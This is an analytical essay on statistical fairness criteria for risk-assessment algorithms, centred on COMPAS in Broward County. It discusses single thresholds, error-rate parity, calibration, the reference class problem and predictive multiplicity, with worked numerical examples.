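The conclusion that everyone should face the same threshold assumes that the costs and benefits are the same for everyone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues grant that detaining a Black defendant might do more social harm than detaining a white one, and that detaining a single parent might do more harm than detaining someone without children. If detention were about a quarter more harmful to Black defendants and their families, its cost in the formula would be 1.24 instead of 1. With the benefit of preventing a crime still at 4, the right threshold for them would be 31% instead of 25%.

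Long thinks there are many reasons to believe detention is worse for Black defendants and their communities, and accepts that this could justify separate thresholds. But the justification would come from the harm of detention, so it would be just as strong if the false positive rates were already equal. The 17% threshold for white defendants would be right only if detaining them did about a third less harm than assumed.

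The claim that both groups lose from parity depends on the effects of each group's threshold staying within that group's community. If most victims of the released defendants were white, the 31% threshold would shift harm from Black defendants to white victims. Total welfare would still fall, but Black communities might well be better off, so the argument against parity would have to rest on total welfare.

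The argument also assumes no budget limit. A health system could in principle screen every adult, so one patient's test does not prevent another's. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues contrast this with a program that pays for rides to court so that fewer people miss a hearing and end up in jail. In their simulation, 5,000 white and 5,000 Black residents have court dates, Black residents tend to live farther from the courthouse, and the program has $10,000 to spend at $5 a mile. The most efficient policy gives about 30% of the rides to Black residents and gets about 730 more people to court. Giving Black residents half the rides reduces that number to about 710. Of 144 Americans presented with this choice, only 19% chose the most efficient policy, and the most common choice was an allocation that matched the population.

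Unlike the Broward County thresholds, the equal split of rides benefits the group it is meant to help, though it results in about 20 fewer court appearances. The critics accept that such tradeoffs are legitimate. In the expanded version of their paper, Corbett-Davies and colleagues treat college admissions the same way, because places are limited and people disagree about how to balance diversity against academic preparation. They advise weighing the consequences openly, since a formal parity requirement could leave a college with a class both less diverse and less well prepared than it could have had.

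This leaves two different arguments for a single threshold. One holds that equally risky people have a claim to the same treatment, and the other holds that a single threshold produces the best results. They agree when costs are equal and nothing is scarce. When they disagree, the expanded version follows the results, and for someone who does that, a single threshold is only a sensible starting point. (Both arguments also need accurate risks, which arrest records may not provide.)

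### A limit on accuracy

The costs in Broward County depend on that county's risk distributions. Smola and Smola prove a more general result about any yes-or-no decision with equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates in two groups. Let p be the share of the whole population for whom the outcome occurs, let p_a and p_b be the two base rates, and let Δ be the difference between the groups in the share flagged. The share of decisions that turn out wrong is then at least

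$$\min(p,\,1-p)\left(1-\frac{\Delta}{|p_a-p_b|}\right)$$

When the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR) are the same in the two groups, the share flagged in a group with base rate p_g is FPR + p_g(TPR − FPR). The difference between the two groups' flagged shares, Δ, therefore equals the difference in base rates times the gap between TPR and FPR. If Δ is small while the base rates are far apart, TPR and FPR must be close together, so the decisions are not very informative and many of them are wrong.

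If two groups are the same size and have base rates of 42% and 27.5%, like groups A and B in the earlier example, the outcome occurs for 34.75% of people overall. If the shares of each group that the court flags can differ by at most 5 percentage points, the error rate must be at least 0.3475 × (1 − 5/14.5), or about 23%. If the shares must be equal, the error rate must be at least 34.75%, the same as if the court flagged nobody.

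This minimum applies no matter how good the court's information is. The court in the example could distinguish only four levels of risk. Using a 50% threshold for everyone, it made 425 errors in 2,000 decisions, an error rate of about 21%, but its flagging rates differed by 20 percentage points between groups.

The bound constrains anyone who wants both equal error rates and similar flagging rates. It does not show that equal error rates alone make predictions worse. A perfect predictor makes no errors in either group, so its error rates are equal, but the shares it flags differ by the full 14.5 points. The bound also counts both kinds of error equally, whereas a court with a 25% threshold considers a missed crime three times as bad as a needless detention.

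With imperfect information, equalizing error rates makes decisions less accurate. In the example, the most accurate rule that equalizes both rates makes about 471 errors instead of 425. It leaves group B's decisions unchanged but requires the court to decide group A's cases less accurately than its records allow. Needless flags in A fall from 100 to 52, but missed cases rise from 120 to about 214.

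### People, coins and rooms

Some philosophers reach a similar conclusion without weighing harms. Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* describes a population in which each person randomly receives a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm uses each label as the person's risk score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

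| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |

The algorithm ignores the rooms, uses the only relevant fact about each person, and makes the best possible predictions. Hedden considers it perfectly fair. Yet of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden collects from the literature, it satisfies only calibration, even though the base rates are equal. A single fair algorithm that violates a criterion is enough to prove that the criterion is not necessary for fairness, so the example does not have to be realistic.

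The difference between the rooms is inframarginal. The same rule makes twice as many mistakes in room B because all of room B's coins are close to 0.5, while most of room A's are far from it.

Hedden's conclusion concerns only whether predictions are unfair to people because of their group, and it leaves open what anyone should do with the predictions. Hedden lists separate thresholds for different groups as one possible remedy when fair predictions lead to unjust results. Someone could therefore accept the argument and still reject the single-threshold rule. Hedden also allows that a violated criterion may be some evidence of unfairness.

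The obvious objection is that people are not coins, which is also the title of a published reply, *People are not coins*, summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. A coin's label describes that coin, whereas a defendant's risk score is based on how often other people with similar records were rearrested. Hedden acknowledges that race, unlike room membership, is a basis of historical oppression and influences the features that algorithms use.

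Random assignment can easily produce large gaps between rooms of 20 people, but it rarely does so between groups of thousands. Chance therefore can't explain a gap as large as Broward County's, and something must connect race with the recorded features or the outcomes. The coin example shows that unequal error rates aren't always unfair, but it doesn't show whether that connection is unfair.

### A complaint about grades

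Long considers the person who has the complaint. Suppose a teacher grades papers from two sections of a course, and every paper deserves either an A or a B. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, of which 2 are mistakes, and 20 Bs in section 2, of which 4 are mistakes. In both sections, 80% of the Bs are correct, but among students who deserved an A, 10% in section 1 and 40% in section 2 got a B.

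Filbert, one of the four students in section 2, complains that being in that section made a wrong grade four times as likely. Long replies that Filbert can object to the mistake but not to any unfairness towards section 2, because the teacher would have graded the same paper by the same standard in either section. By the same reasoning, a Black defendant whom a court needlessly detained can object to the detention, but the false positive rate for Black defendants is not grounds for a further complaint.

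The example needs a small correction because a B is equally reliable in both sections, but 10% of the As in section 1 are wrong, compared with 40% in section 2. If 10% of As were wrong in both sections, the teacher would have to give about 24 Bs in section 2, and nearly half of the students there who deserved an A would get a B. The gap between the sections would be wider, and Long's point would still hold. If the teacher uses one standard, the papers that deserve an A must look like B papers more often in section 2 than in section 1. Filbert's complaint would be justified if the teacher had instead marked section 2 down because of its reputation.

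Long accepts that some statistical differences are unfair. Suppose that a score of 8 means an 80% risk for white defendants but only a 60% risk for Black defendants, and that a court unknowingly detains everyone with an 8. A Black defendant with that score then has a 40% chance of being detained needlessly, compared with 20% for a white defendant. In effect, the court has set a lower risk threshold for Black defendants. Long therefore considers calibration necessary for fairness once the decision-maker has chosen thresholds that weigh everyone's interests properly.

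Requiring equal false positive rates, by contrast, changes thresholds without regard to anyone's interests. Long illustrates this by imagining a government that pays people with a high risk of rearrest. Equal false positive rates would then require a higher threshold for Black defendants, so fewer of them would be paid. A supporter of error-rate parity could fairly reply that nobody would demand equal false positive rates when being flagged is a benefit. But that reply treats parity as a way to prevent a particular harm, whereas Long is arguing against the view that parity matters in itself.

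Long overstates one premise, that under a calibrated score and one threshold, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. Group A became a counterexample when it gained 700 low-risk members. The objection still holds after this correction, because neither a group's base rate nor the shape of its risk distribution determines how much a mistake harms anyone.

Long and Hedden both reject other fairness criteria but keep calibration. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* disputes this by comparing algorithms with ordinary hiring. It argues that people do not think a lack of calibration is enough to make a hiring process unfairly biased. If algorithms should meet the same standard as people, then calibration is not necessary for fairness, and adjusting an algorithm's results to reduce a gap in false positive rates is acceptable in principle. This removes one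 objection to such adjustments but gives no reason to make them, and the losses in the Broward County example would be the same.

In *Just Machines*, Castro rejects both calibration and error-rate parity as tests of fairness, arguing that they measure only formal fairness, the impartial application of rules, which is neither necessary nor sufficient to avoid wrongful bias. In one of Castro's examples, a school district interviews only teachers from colleges whose graduates have raised pupils' test scores the most. Minority teachers tend to work in schools with less money, where scores are hard to raise, and the colleges that do best are not diverse. The district applies one rule to every applicant and still treats minority teachers unfairly. A defender of the single-threshold rule would answer that test scores were a poor measure of teaching, so the district never compared applicants by how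 well they would teach. The district would need a better measure to act on that answer.

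## The case for keeping group error rates

The minority teachers in Castro's school district were at a disadvantage before the district read any applications. Checking the district's threshold would not reveal this, because it was the same for every applicant. Defenders of group error rates have cases like this in mind. They mostly accept that these rates, as averages over a whole group, reveal little about the threshold, but they think the rates are worth having for other reasons.

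### Why some people are so far from the threshold

In *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of their textbook, Barocas and colleagues present inframarginality as a flaw in an older test for biased lending, but add that it "can also be seen as a benefit". A test at the margin takes the applicants' characteristics as given. It might show that a bank refuses men and women at the same level of risk, but it gives no reason to ask why so many members of one group are so far from that level. The cause may lie outside the bank, in schools, workplaces or policing. Barocas and colleagues would prefer to trace such causes directly, but when the data don't allow that, they suggest starting with averages over whole groups.

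The same chapter describes Lauren Rivera's book *Pedigree*, a study of hiring at elite consulting, banking and law firms. Rivera conducted 120 interviews and worked for nine months in one firm's human resources department. Interviewers paid surprising attention to applicants' leisure activities, and firms treated admission to an elite university as a sign of ability, although both depend heavily on family background. If such a firm held every applicant to the same standard, a test at the margin would find nothing wrong, even if most applicants from poor families fell far below that standard. But if the firm could find out who would have done the job well, it would probably see that it had rejected a much larger share of the good candidates from poor families than of those from rich ones.

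Corbett-Davies and colleagues agree that differences in reoffending between Black and white defendants result from past social and economic discrimination. They deny that this makes the risk estimates inaccurate, or that altering the estimates would lead to better policy. For example, if a defendant has a 60% risk of reoffending because of bad schools and unstable housing, a higher threshold will not improve the schools or the housing.

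A more serious difficulty is that error rates are an unreliable guide to upstream injustice. In the earlier example, prosecutors start enforcing minor drug laws mostly against Black people. This injustice occurs before the cases reach court, and it lowers the false positive rate for Black defendants, so an auditor looking for a high rate would miss it. The full risk distribution would be more useful, because the newly arrested defendants would appear as a bulge at the low end.

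It is worth asking why people are far from the threshold. A gap in error rates sometimes gives observers a reason to ask this, as it did in Broward County, but the single-threshold rule does not.

### The burden of mistakes

In a bail court, a false positive can mean jailing someone who would have committed no crime. If courts detained everyone with a higher-risk label from COMPAS, then among defendants in ProPublica's data who committed no new crime, Black defendants would be about twice as likely as white defendants to be jailed for the sake of public safety. People who make this argument usually care less about false negatives, because a mistaken release benefits the defendant, and the harm to the public depends on the number of such releases, not on how they are split between groups.

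The harm also spreads beyond the person in jail. In *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, Huq (2019) argues that constitutional doctrine is poorly suited to judging the racial effects of these tools. Both sides of the dispute over error rates cite the article, Barocas and colleagues for the point that incarceration affects whole communities, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues for the possibility that detaining a Black defendant does more social harm than detaining a white one.

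The false positive rate, however, has the wrong denominator for measuring the burden on a community. It divides mistaken flags by the number of defendants who would not have reoffended, whereas a neighborhood is affected by how many of its residents are in jail. When 500 low-risk people joined group A in the earlier example, A's false positive rate fell sharply, but the court still wrongly flagged the same 100 people. Corbett-Davies and colleagues therefore call it a misconception that the false positive rate is a reasonable measure of a group's well-being. The number of wrongful detentions per thousand residents would be a better measure.

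The false positive rate also leaves out much of the harm to families. A child loses a jailed parent whether or not that parent would have reoffended. If courts had detained all 2,174 Black defendants labeled higher-risk, every detention would have contributed to the harm to families and neighborhoods, but the false positive rate would include only the 805 defendants who were not rearrested.

A court could count this harm when it sets its detention thresholds, but that method adds up harms one defendant at a time. Suppose that the tenth detention on a street does more damage than the first, because fewer neighbors are left to look after children or pay the rent. The harm of detaining one resident then depends on how many others the court detains. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that threshold rules are less useful when decisions "cannot be considered in isolation." A group with many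 members above the threshold would then have a claim to more lenient treatment because of its risk distribution. This seems to be the most promising version of the burden argument. The argument's strength depends on how quickly the harm grows as detentions become more concentrated, which error rates do not measure.

### Error ratios as a warning

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the law professor Hellman (2020) makes a more modest claim, beginning with a distinction between what a decision-maker should believe and what they should do. In one example, a bat gets into a house and a pediatrician recommends rabies shots for the baby who lives there. The doctor thinks it very unlikely that the baby has rabies, but recommends the shots because the disease is fatal without early treatment. In another, a juror who is 75% confident that John punched Bill should vote to acquit John in a criminal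 trial but to hold him liable in a civil one, because a mistaken conviction is much worse than a mistaken award of damages.

Precision and calibration concern what a judge should believe about a person with a given score. Hellman concludes that they are poor measures of fair treatment, which concerns actions rather than beliefs. For example, if an exam reflects women's knowledge more accurately than men's, nobody can tell whether it is unfair to men without knowing whether its mistakes tend to raise or lower their grades.

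Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. Lawyers already compare these errors. The jurist William Blackstone's maxim holds that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS had a ratio of about 1.5 for Black defendants and 0.8 for white ones. It erred more often by being too harsh on Black defendants and too lenient on white ones, which looks like two different views of how bad it is to jail an innocent person.

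A court can have unequal error ratios without weighing mistakes differently across groups. The court in the earlier example held groups A and B to the same 50% threshold, and so gave equal weight to both kinds of mistake in both groups. Its ratio was still 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B, because the ratio is an inframarginal statistic like the others. Hellman is aware of this criticism and argues that unequal ratios suggest something is likely amiss, not that they are unfair in themselves. The tool may rely on biased data, or it may compound an earlier injustice, as when discrimination leaves someone without stable housing and a court then detains them partly for that reason.

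When the same threshold applies to every group, error rates nearly always differ between groups even if nothing is wrong, so the existence of a gap is weak evidence of a problem. A large gap is stronger evidence, but mainly that the groups' risk distributions differ. Biased data and past injustice are two possible reasons for that difference, so it makes sense to investigate, and Hellman asks for little more than that.

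The distinction between belief and action is less convincing as an argument against calibration. The juror reaches different verdicts because criminal and civil trials have different standards of proof. Each standard is in effect a threshold that applies to everyone in that kind of trial. Once the harms of mistakes have determined the threshold, the right decision depends on what the judge should believe about the defendant's risk. If the scores overstate the risk of one group, as COMPAS scores do for women in Broward County, a judge who trusts the scores will treat that group more harshly.

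Hellman and the critics of error rates propose similar remedies. Hellman recommends making the tool more accurate rather than adjusting thresholds until the ratios match. If necessary, the tool could use race to determine which other facts matter. For example, unstable housing may predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also want risk estimates to use group membership where it improves them.

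Hellman expects greater accuracy to reduce the unfairness. A perfect predictor would do so, but a partial improvement can widen the gap. Suppose the court learns that, of the 200 members of group A at 40% risk, 100 have a risk of 15% and the other 100 a risk of 65%. The court now flags the 100 at 65%. On average, 65 of them would have had the outcome and 35 would not.

The court's total mistakes in group A fall from 220 to 190, but its false positives rise from 100 to 135. A's false positive rate rises from 17.2% to 23.3%, and its ratio of false positives to false negatives from 0.8 to 2.5, much further from B's 0.5. The court therefore looks more suspicious by Hellman's measure, even though it has become more accurate.

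### Whether parity leads to better data

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defends equalized odds, or parity in both false positive and false negative rates, on the grounds that it encourages designers to find features that predict well for everyone.

A ROC curve shows the share of true cases a predictor catches at each false positive rate, and each group has its own curve. A rule with equal error rates has to operate at a point that the predictions can reach in every group, so the group with the worst predictions limits what the designer can achieve for all of them. A designer who wants better decisions therefore has to improve the predictions for that group. Without a requirement to equalize error rates, a bank might not collect better data on a small minority, because doing so would barely change its overall accuracy.

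Corbett-Davies and colleagues reply with their Broward County experiment. By the argument they are answering, a higher false positive rate is a sign that the designer knows too little about that group, but the original estimates were about equally informative for Black and white defendants. The false positive rates matched only after the researchers discarded so much information about Black defendants that the estimates ranked them by risk little better than guessing. The AUC, which measures how well the estimates rank people, fell from 0.76 to 0.57 for that group. A designer required to equalize false positive rates could therefore comply by discarding information about Black defendants.

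This is a strong objection to requiring parity in false positive rates alone, but a weaker one to equalized odds, which also requires parity in false negative rates. At an AUC of 0.57, the degraded estimates would probably identify few more future offenders than random selection would, while the estimates for white defendants would identify many more. The false negative rates would then be far apart, so the designer would not have satisfied equalized odds.

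Groups A and B can show what equalized odds rewards. The AUC is 0.84 for A and 0.80 for B, so the predictions are worse for B even though A has the higher false positive rate. Suppose, as before, that new information splits one group's 200 people at 40% risk into 100 at 15% and 100 at 65%. The table gives the court's total mistakes in 2,000 decisions under a 50% threshold and under the most accurate rule that equalizes both error rates.

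| | One threshold | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original information | 425 | 471 |
| New information about A | 395 | 471 |
| New information about B | 395 | 424 |

With one threshold, the court gains equally from learning more about either group. With equal error rates, it gains nothing from learning more about A, because B's poorer predictions still limit both groups, while learning more about B prevents 47 mistakes instead of 30. So the incentive that Hardt, Price and Srebro describe is real, and fairly large in this example.

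However, it favors the group with the worse predictions, which may not be the group with more false positives. Parity would not make the court learn more about A. In Broward County, the estimates were about equally informative for both groups, so there is little reason to think equalized odds would have led to better data on Black defendants in particular. The equal-rates rule also makes more mistakes than the single threshold in every row of the table.

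Better data may not be available at a reasonable price. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that a few features often provide most of the predictive power, and adding more brings diminishing returns. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* describes investing in better features and more data as an alternative always open to the designer, but a designer who finds none is left with separate thresholds for each group or random decisions.

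### Faces and dialects

The inframarginality objection has much less force when a system recognizes something instead of forecasting it. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial tools, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, that label a photographed face as female or male. *Testing discrimination in practice* reports that the tools' error rates were 8.1 to 20.6 percentage points higher for female faces than for male ones, and 11.8 to 19.2 points higher for darker faces than for lighter ones. The tools misclassified 20.8% to 34.7% of darker female faces.

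Differences in risk distributions cannot explain these gaps. Most photographs contain enough information for a competent human observer to tell what the tool is trying to determine. In the terms used for bail, nearly everyone's "risk" is close to 0 or 1. Almost everyone above any threshold then has the outcome, so a good predictor has a false positive rate near zero in every group, whatever the group's base rate. If one group has many more errors, the tool or its data is at fault.

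There is also no difference in qualification that could justify unequal results. A bank can defend refusing more applicants from one group by showing that they were less likely to repay, but nobody is less entitled to have a computer read their face or identify their language correctly. A 2016 study of langid.py, a widely used program that identifies the language of a text, found that it classified 13.2% of tweets in African-American English as non-English, compared with 7.6% of tweets in dialects more common among white Americans. The informality of the tweets might "explain" the gap, but Barocas and colleagues consider this irrelevant because the program would still work less well for one group of users.

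Error rates are also easier to measure in these tasks, because a person can check the answer for every photograph or tweet. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans, so it cannot observe its error rates directly.

A gap in error rates still doesn't show what caused it. In a follow-up on the face tools, Vidya Muthukumar and colleagues pointed to training sets full of celebrities, which may have taught the tools to treat prominent makeup as a sign that a face was female. They argued against the common explanation that the tools had seen too few photographs of darker-skinned people.

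The incentive argument also works better here. If a gap comes from poor data or poor design, the company can close it by improving the tool, and all three companies have worked to reduce theirs. (A company could still reach parity by making its tool worse for the better-served group, but it would have little reason to.)

How far the inframarginality objection applies depends on how much uncertainty remains once the features are known, not on whether the outcome lies in the future. A patient either has diabetes now or does not, but age, body mass index and race are not enough to tell which. The objection therefore applies in full to diabetes screening based on those features. It would not apply to a machine that misread one group's blood tests more often than another's. Face recognition becomes somewhat more like the screening case when the photograph is very blurred, because the person's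 identity is then less certain.

### What people judge to be fair

Cancer detection can fall on either side of that line, depending on how much a scan or medical record reveals. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) used cancer detection to study how people judge gaps that might have either kind of cause. The MIT researchers asked 85 participants about a hypothetical hospital with an AI system that predicts cancer in two groups, Race A and Race B.

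Each question gave the accuracy of a model trained only on Race A, the accuracy of one trained only on Race B, and the amount of training data for each race. In one example, the separate models were 88% accurate for A and 78% for B, and A had three times as much data. Participants rated three possible final systems from 1 (most unfair) to 7 (most fair). The first was 88% accurate for both races, the second was 83% for both, and the third kept the original 88% and 78%.

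The researchers varied the accuracies in seven ways. They gave no figures, gave both races the same figure (90% or 70%), or put one race ten percentage points ahead of the other, in both directions and at two levels of accuracy. They varied the amount of data in four ways, leaving it unspecified or making it equal, 3 times as large for race A, or 20 times as large for race A. Every participant answered a question on each of the 28 combinations, in random order.

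When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred the systems that treated the races equally. When the researchers gave no accuracies, participants preferred the system that was equally accurate at the higher level. When the separate models differed in accuracy by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that preserved the difference. Its lead over the system with equal accuracy at the midpoint was statistically significant, but its lead over the system with equal accuracy at the higher level was less certain, reaching only p < 0.1 in three of four comparisons.

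The amount of data affected these judgments. When the race with the more accurate model also had 3 or 20 times as much data, participants still rated preserving the gap highest, but the differences between the options were not significant. When the race with more data had the less accurate model, the preference for preserving the gap was significant in three of four comparisons. Tong and colleagues infer that participants were more willing to accept a gap when they thought one group's cancers were harder to detect than when they thought the hospital had too little data.

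Participants tended to rate a system that is 88% accurate for both races as less fair than one that is 88% accurate for A and 78% accurate for B, even though the first system is better for B and no worse for A. Tong and colleagues suggest that people judged each system against the accuracies they had seen first. Participants who knew something about machine learning may also have rated the first system lower because they did not believe that a combined model could do so well for B. In either case, some of the ratings may reflect what people expected rather than what they thought was fair.

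The sample is small and unusual. Of the 380 people who began the survey, 186 did not finish, and the researchers excluded another 109 for answers that were inconsistent, hurried or nearly all the same, leaving 85. They recruited participants through a computer science department's mailing lists, graduate dormitories and LinkedIn groups for data scientists between November 2023 and January 2024. The average age was about 30, and 52 of the 85 rated their knowledge of machine learning above the midpoint of the scale. In their statistical tests, the researchers also treated the ratings of the three systems as if they came from different people, although each participant rated all three.

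The study is reasonable evidence that people like the participants do not simply equate fairness with equal accuracy, and that they want to know where a gap comes from. Tong and colleagues go further and conclude that common fairness metrics, such as equal error rates, may conflict with how people judge fairness. But participants saw only overall accuracy, which does not distinguish a missed cancer from a false alarm, and the scenario did not involve jailing anyone. The researchers labeled the groups Race A and Race B to keep participants' views about real groups out of their answers, but this also removed the history of discrimination on which much of the case for group error rates depends.

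## Whether an individual has a risk when the outcome is yes or no

The inframarginality objection depends on how far people's risks are from a threshold, so it assumes that each person has a level of risk. But a defendant either reoffends within two years or does not, and nobody can replay those two years to see how often each happens. If a court puts a defendant's risk at 40%, either outcome is compatible with that figure. A sceptic can therefore ask whether the 40% describes the defendant at all.

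### One person, many groups

Insurers and doctors usually get a probability by counting. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, asks how likely a man called Sam is to die in the next 12 months. An insurer could count deaths among people who match Sam's age, sex and smoking habits, or among people who also match his diet and exercise. The two counts will usually give different answers, and both ignore things the insurer may know about Sam. A group whose frequency stands in for an individual's probability is called a reference class, and the difficulty of choosing one when everybody belongs to many groups is the *reference class problem*.

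*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes an insurer that asks only for a client's age. It would calculate a different risk if it knew only that the client was a man. The insurer could combine the two facts and count deaths among men of that age, but the client's job, weight and medical history could also change the estimate.

Matching on everything doesn't work either, because as the description gets more detailed, fewer people match it, until only Sam is left. Dawid calls the probability given all there is to know about Sam a "deep" risk, and sees little evidence that such a number exists. Someone who knew enough about the molecules in the thumb, the coin and the air might be able to predict even a coin toss perfectly.

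*The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) reviews evidence that valid prediction methods can give the same patient very different risks. The choice of reference class can also be a moral matter. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) describes a woman at a club who used the race of its attendants to guess the role of a man named Franklin. His clothes, either a uniform or dinner attire, would have been a better guide.

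*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) applies the problem to fairness metrics. Hu draws on the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued that the problem arises under every major interpretation of probability and was pessimistic about solving it. In Hu's main example, an algorithm gives a score of 8 to Emily, a white woman aged 20. Among people with that score, the outcome occurs for 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women and 70% of white women aged 20. A court with a threshold of 75% would detain Emily if it used the rate for white people or for 20-year-olds, but release her if it used the rate for women.

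The algorithm in this example is calibrated by race and by age, but not by sex. Long and Hedden both value calibration because it makes a score mean the same thing for every group. Hu replies that it does so only if the chosen groups are the right reference classes for everyone. No imperfect algorithm can be calibrated for every possible group, since one such group consists of exactly the people it got wrong. And anyone who knew the right reference class for each person could look up that person's probability and wouldn't need calibration to interpret the score. Hedden's coins avoid this problem only because each is labeled with its true chance.

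Hu's argument is strong against the claim that calibration by race determines what Emily's score means. It is a weaker reason to refuse to choose a number, because someone who knows all three facts about Emily has no obvious reason to prefer 80% to 70%. The choice is harder when nobody recorded the next relevant fact, or when too few people share it to estimate a rate. Hu also extends the argument to other group metrics. Emily belongs to several groups with different false positive rates, so we can't infer her own chance of being wrongly flagged from any one group's rate.

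### One person under five records

The two-group example shows how much a person's risk depends on the choice of features. Group A had 400 people at 10% risk and 200 at each of 40%, 60% and 90%. Suppose a court uses a less detailed record, in which the last three sets of people look the same. The outcome will occur for 80 + 120 + 180 = 380 of those 600 people, so each of them now has a risk of 63.3%. The 200 people who were at 40% are now above the 50% threshold, although nothing about them has changed.

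One of those 200 people, Robin, will not have the outcome. The table shows Robin's risk under five possible records, from least to most informative. The fourth record adds the information from an earlier variation, which splits the people at 40% risk into 100 at 15% and 100 at 65%. Robin is in the 65% group.

| What the record distinguishes | Robin's risk | Decision at 50% | A's false positive rate | Mistakes in A |
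|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only membership of A | 42% | Not flagged | 0% | 420 |
| Two levels of risk | 63.3% | Flagged | 37.9% | 260 |
| The original four levels | 40% | Not flagged | 17.2% | 220 |
| Five levels | 65% | Flagged | 23.3% | 190 |
| Everything that affects the outcome | 0% | Not flagged | 0% | 0 |

The risks in every row are calibrated. When 40% of the people at a given risk level have the outcome, a better record only spreads their risks around 40%, as when it splits them into groups at 15% and 65%. The court makes fewer mistakes at each step, but its decision about Robin changes every time.

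The first and last rows are the two limits. With no features beyond group membership, everyone has the group's base rate. With perfect features, every risk is 0 or 1 and the errors vanish, so the inframarginality problem exists only when the record leaves some uncertainty. (If outcomes depend partly on real chance, no record could reach the last row.)

Corbett-Davies and colleagues call r(x) the "true" risk, which can suggest a fact about the person, but they define it as the true frequency of the outcome among people with the same values of the chosen features.

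### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even after a court has chosen which features to use, it may have too few records to measure the risk for each combination of them. Measuring a frequency near 40% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 370 people. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 possible combinations, so measuring every combination that precisely would take nearly 380,000 people. ProPublica's data covered about 7,000. Designers therefore use models that estimate the risk for rare combinations from more common ones, and there are many ways to do that.

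Models with similar overall accuracy can make different predictions about the same individuals, which researchers call *predictive multiplicity*. They call the models that perform about equally well the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

Suppose the court's record now includes employment and housing, and two companies each build a simple model from it. For the 200 people in group A who were at 40%, the first company's model uses only employment and the second's uses only housing.

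| Record | People | Outcome occurs | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed, unstable housing | 60 | 55 | 65% | 65% |
| Unemployed, stable housing | 40 | 10 | 65% | 15% |
| Employed, unstable housing | 40 | 10 | 15% | 65% |
| Employed, stable housing | 60 | 5 | 15% | 15% |

Both models are calibrated, and each leads to 190 mistakes in group A. But they lead to opposite decisions about the 80 people in the middle rows. If Robin is unemployed and has stable housing, whether the court flags Robin depends on which supplier it chooses.

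A bank that refuses a loan based on one model's prediction has trouble defending the refusal if an equally accurate model would have led it to approve the loan. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that an earlier paper by Black, Raghavan and Barocas called this kind of problem a "crisis of justifiability".

Several measures describe how much the models in a set disagree about a single person. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines the prediction range as the range of probabilities that the models give that person. Robin's prediction range is 50 percentage points. Pairwise disagreement is the average disagreement between pairs of models about the person, and discrepancy is the share of models that disagree with a chosen reference model.

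The frequency of such conflicts depends on the models and the data. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that relying on a single medical model exposes some patients to predictions that depend on a random seed, the number that starts the random steps in training. Another medical study, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), found a gap between two models in 5.7% of patient subgroups. With five models, 42.4% of subgroups had a gap between at least two of them.

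The second figure somewhat overstates the problem, because not all five models were in the class of nearly equal models that the study had specified in advance. The ranking of subgroups by vulnerability in one part of the data was also almost uncorrelated with the ranking in another (a correlation of 0.03). The study is therefore better evidence that the choice of comparison matters than that any particular subgroup is at risk.

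In criminal justice, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) finds that many distinct, similarly accurate models can exist without much disagreement, because their predictions may overlap for most people. Multiplicity may therefore be far less severe than worst-case calculations suggest.

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, 2026) proposes that companies report these conflicts for each person, and argues that this could help them meet the accuracy provisions of the EU's AI Act. Such a report would be more useful to an individual than a single accuracy figure, which was the same for both of Robin's models.

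### Risk relative to information

The simplest reply to the sceptic is that a decision needs only a probability given the available information. *Objective Probability* (2013) argues that for practical decisions the distinction between repeatable and unique events is untenable and seriously misleading. Someone could in principle know enough about a particular coin toss to predict it, but bettors lack that knowledge, so they rightly treat tosses as repeatable.

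Dawid ends up with a similar view. Having found that no group frequency uniquely defines an individual's risk, he reverses the question and asks what frequencies can reveal about a forecaster who has already given each individual a probability. He sets out a series of increasingly strict tests, using the example of a weather forecaster:

1. *Overall calibration* requires the average forecast to match the share of days on which it rains. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always announces 50% passes.
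2. *Probability calibration* looks only at the days with a particular forecast. The forecaster still passes, since it rains on half of the days with a forecast of 50%.
3. *Subset calibration* applies the same comparison to days chosen without regard to the weather, such as every second day. The forecaster now fails, because it rains on all of those days or none of them.
4. *Information-based calibration* applies it to every subset that someone could pick out using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days.

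Dawid calls a forecaster's probabilities valid for a given body of information if they are based only on that information and pass the fourth test. Over an endless series of forecasts, any two sets of probabilities that are valid for the same information must converge. Group frequencies therefore constrain individual risks and, in the long run, almost determine them.

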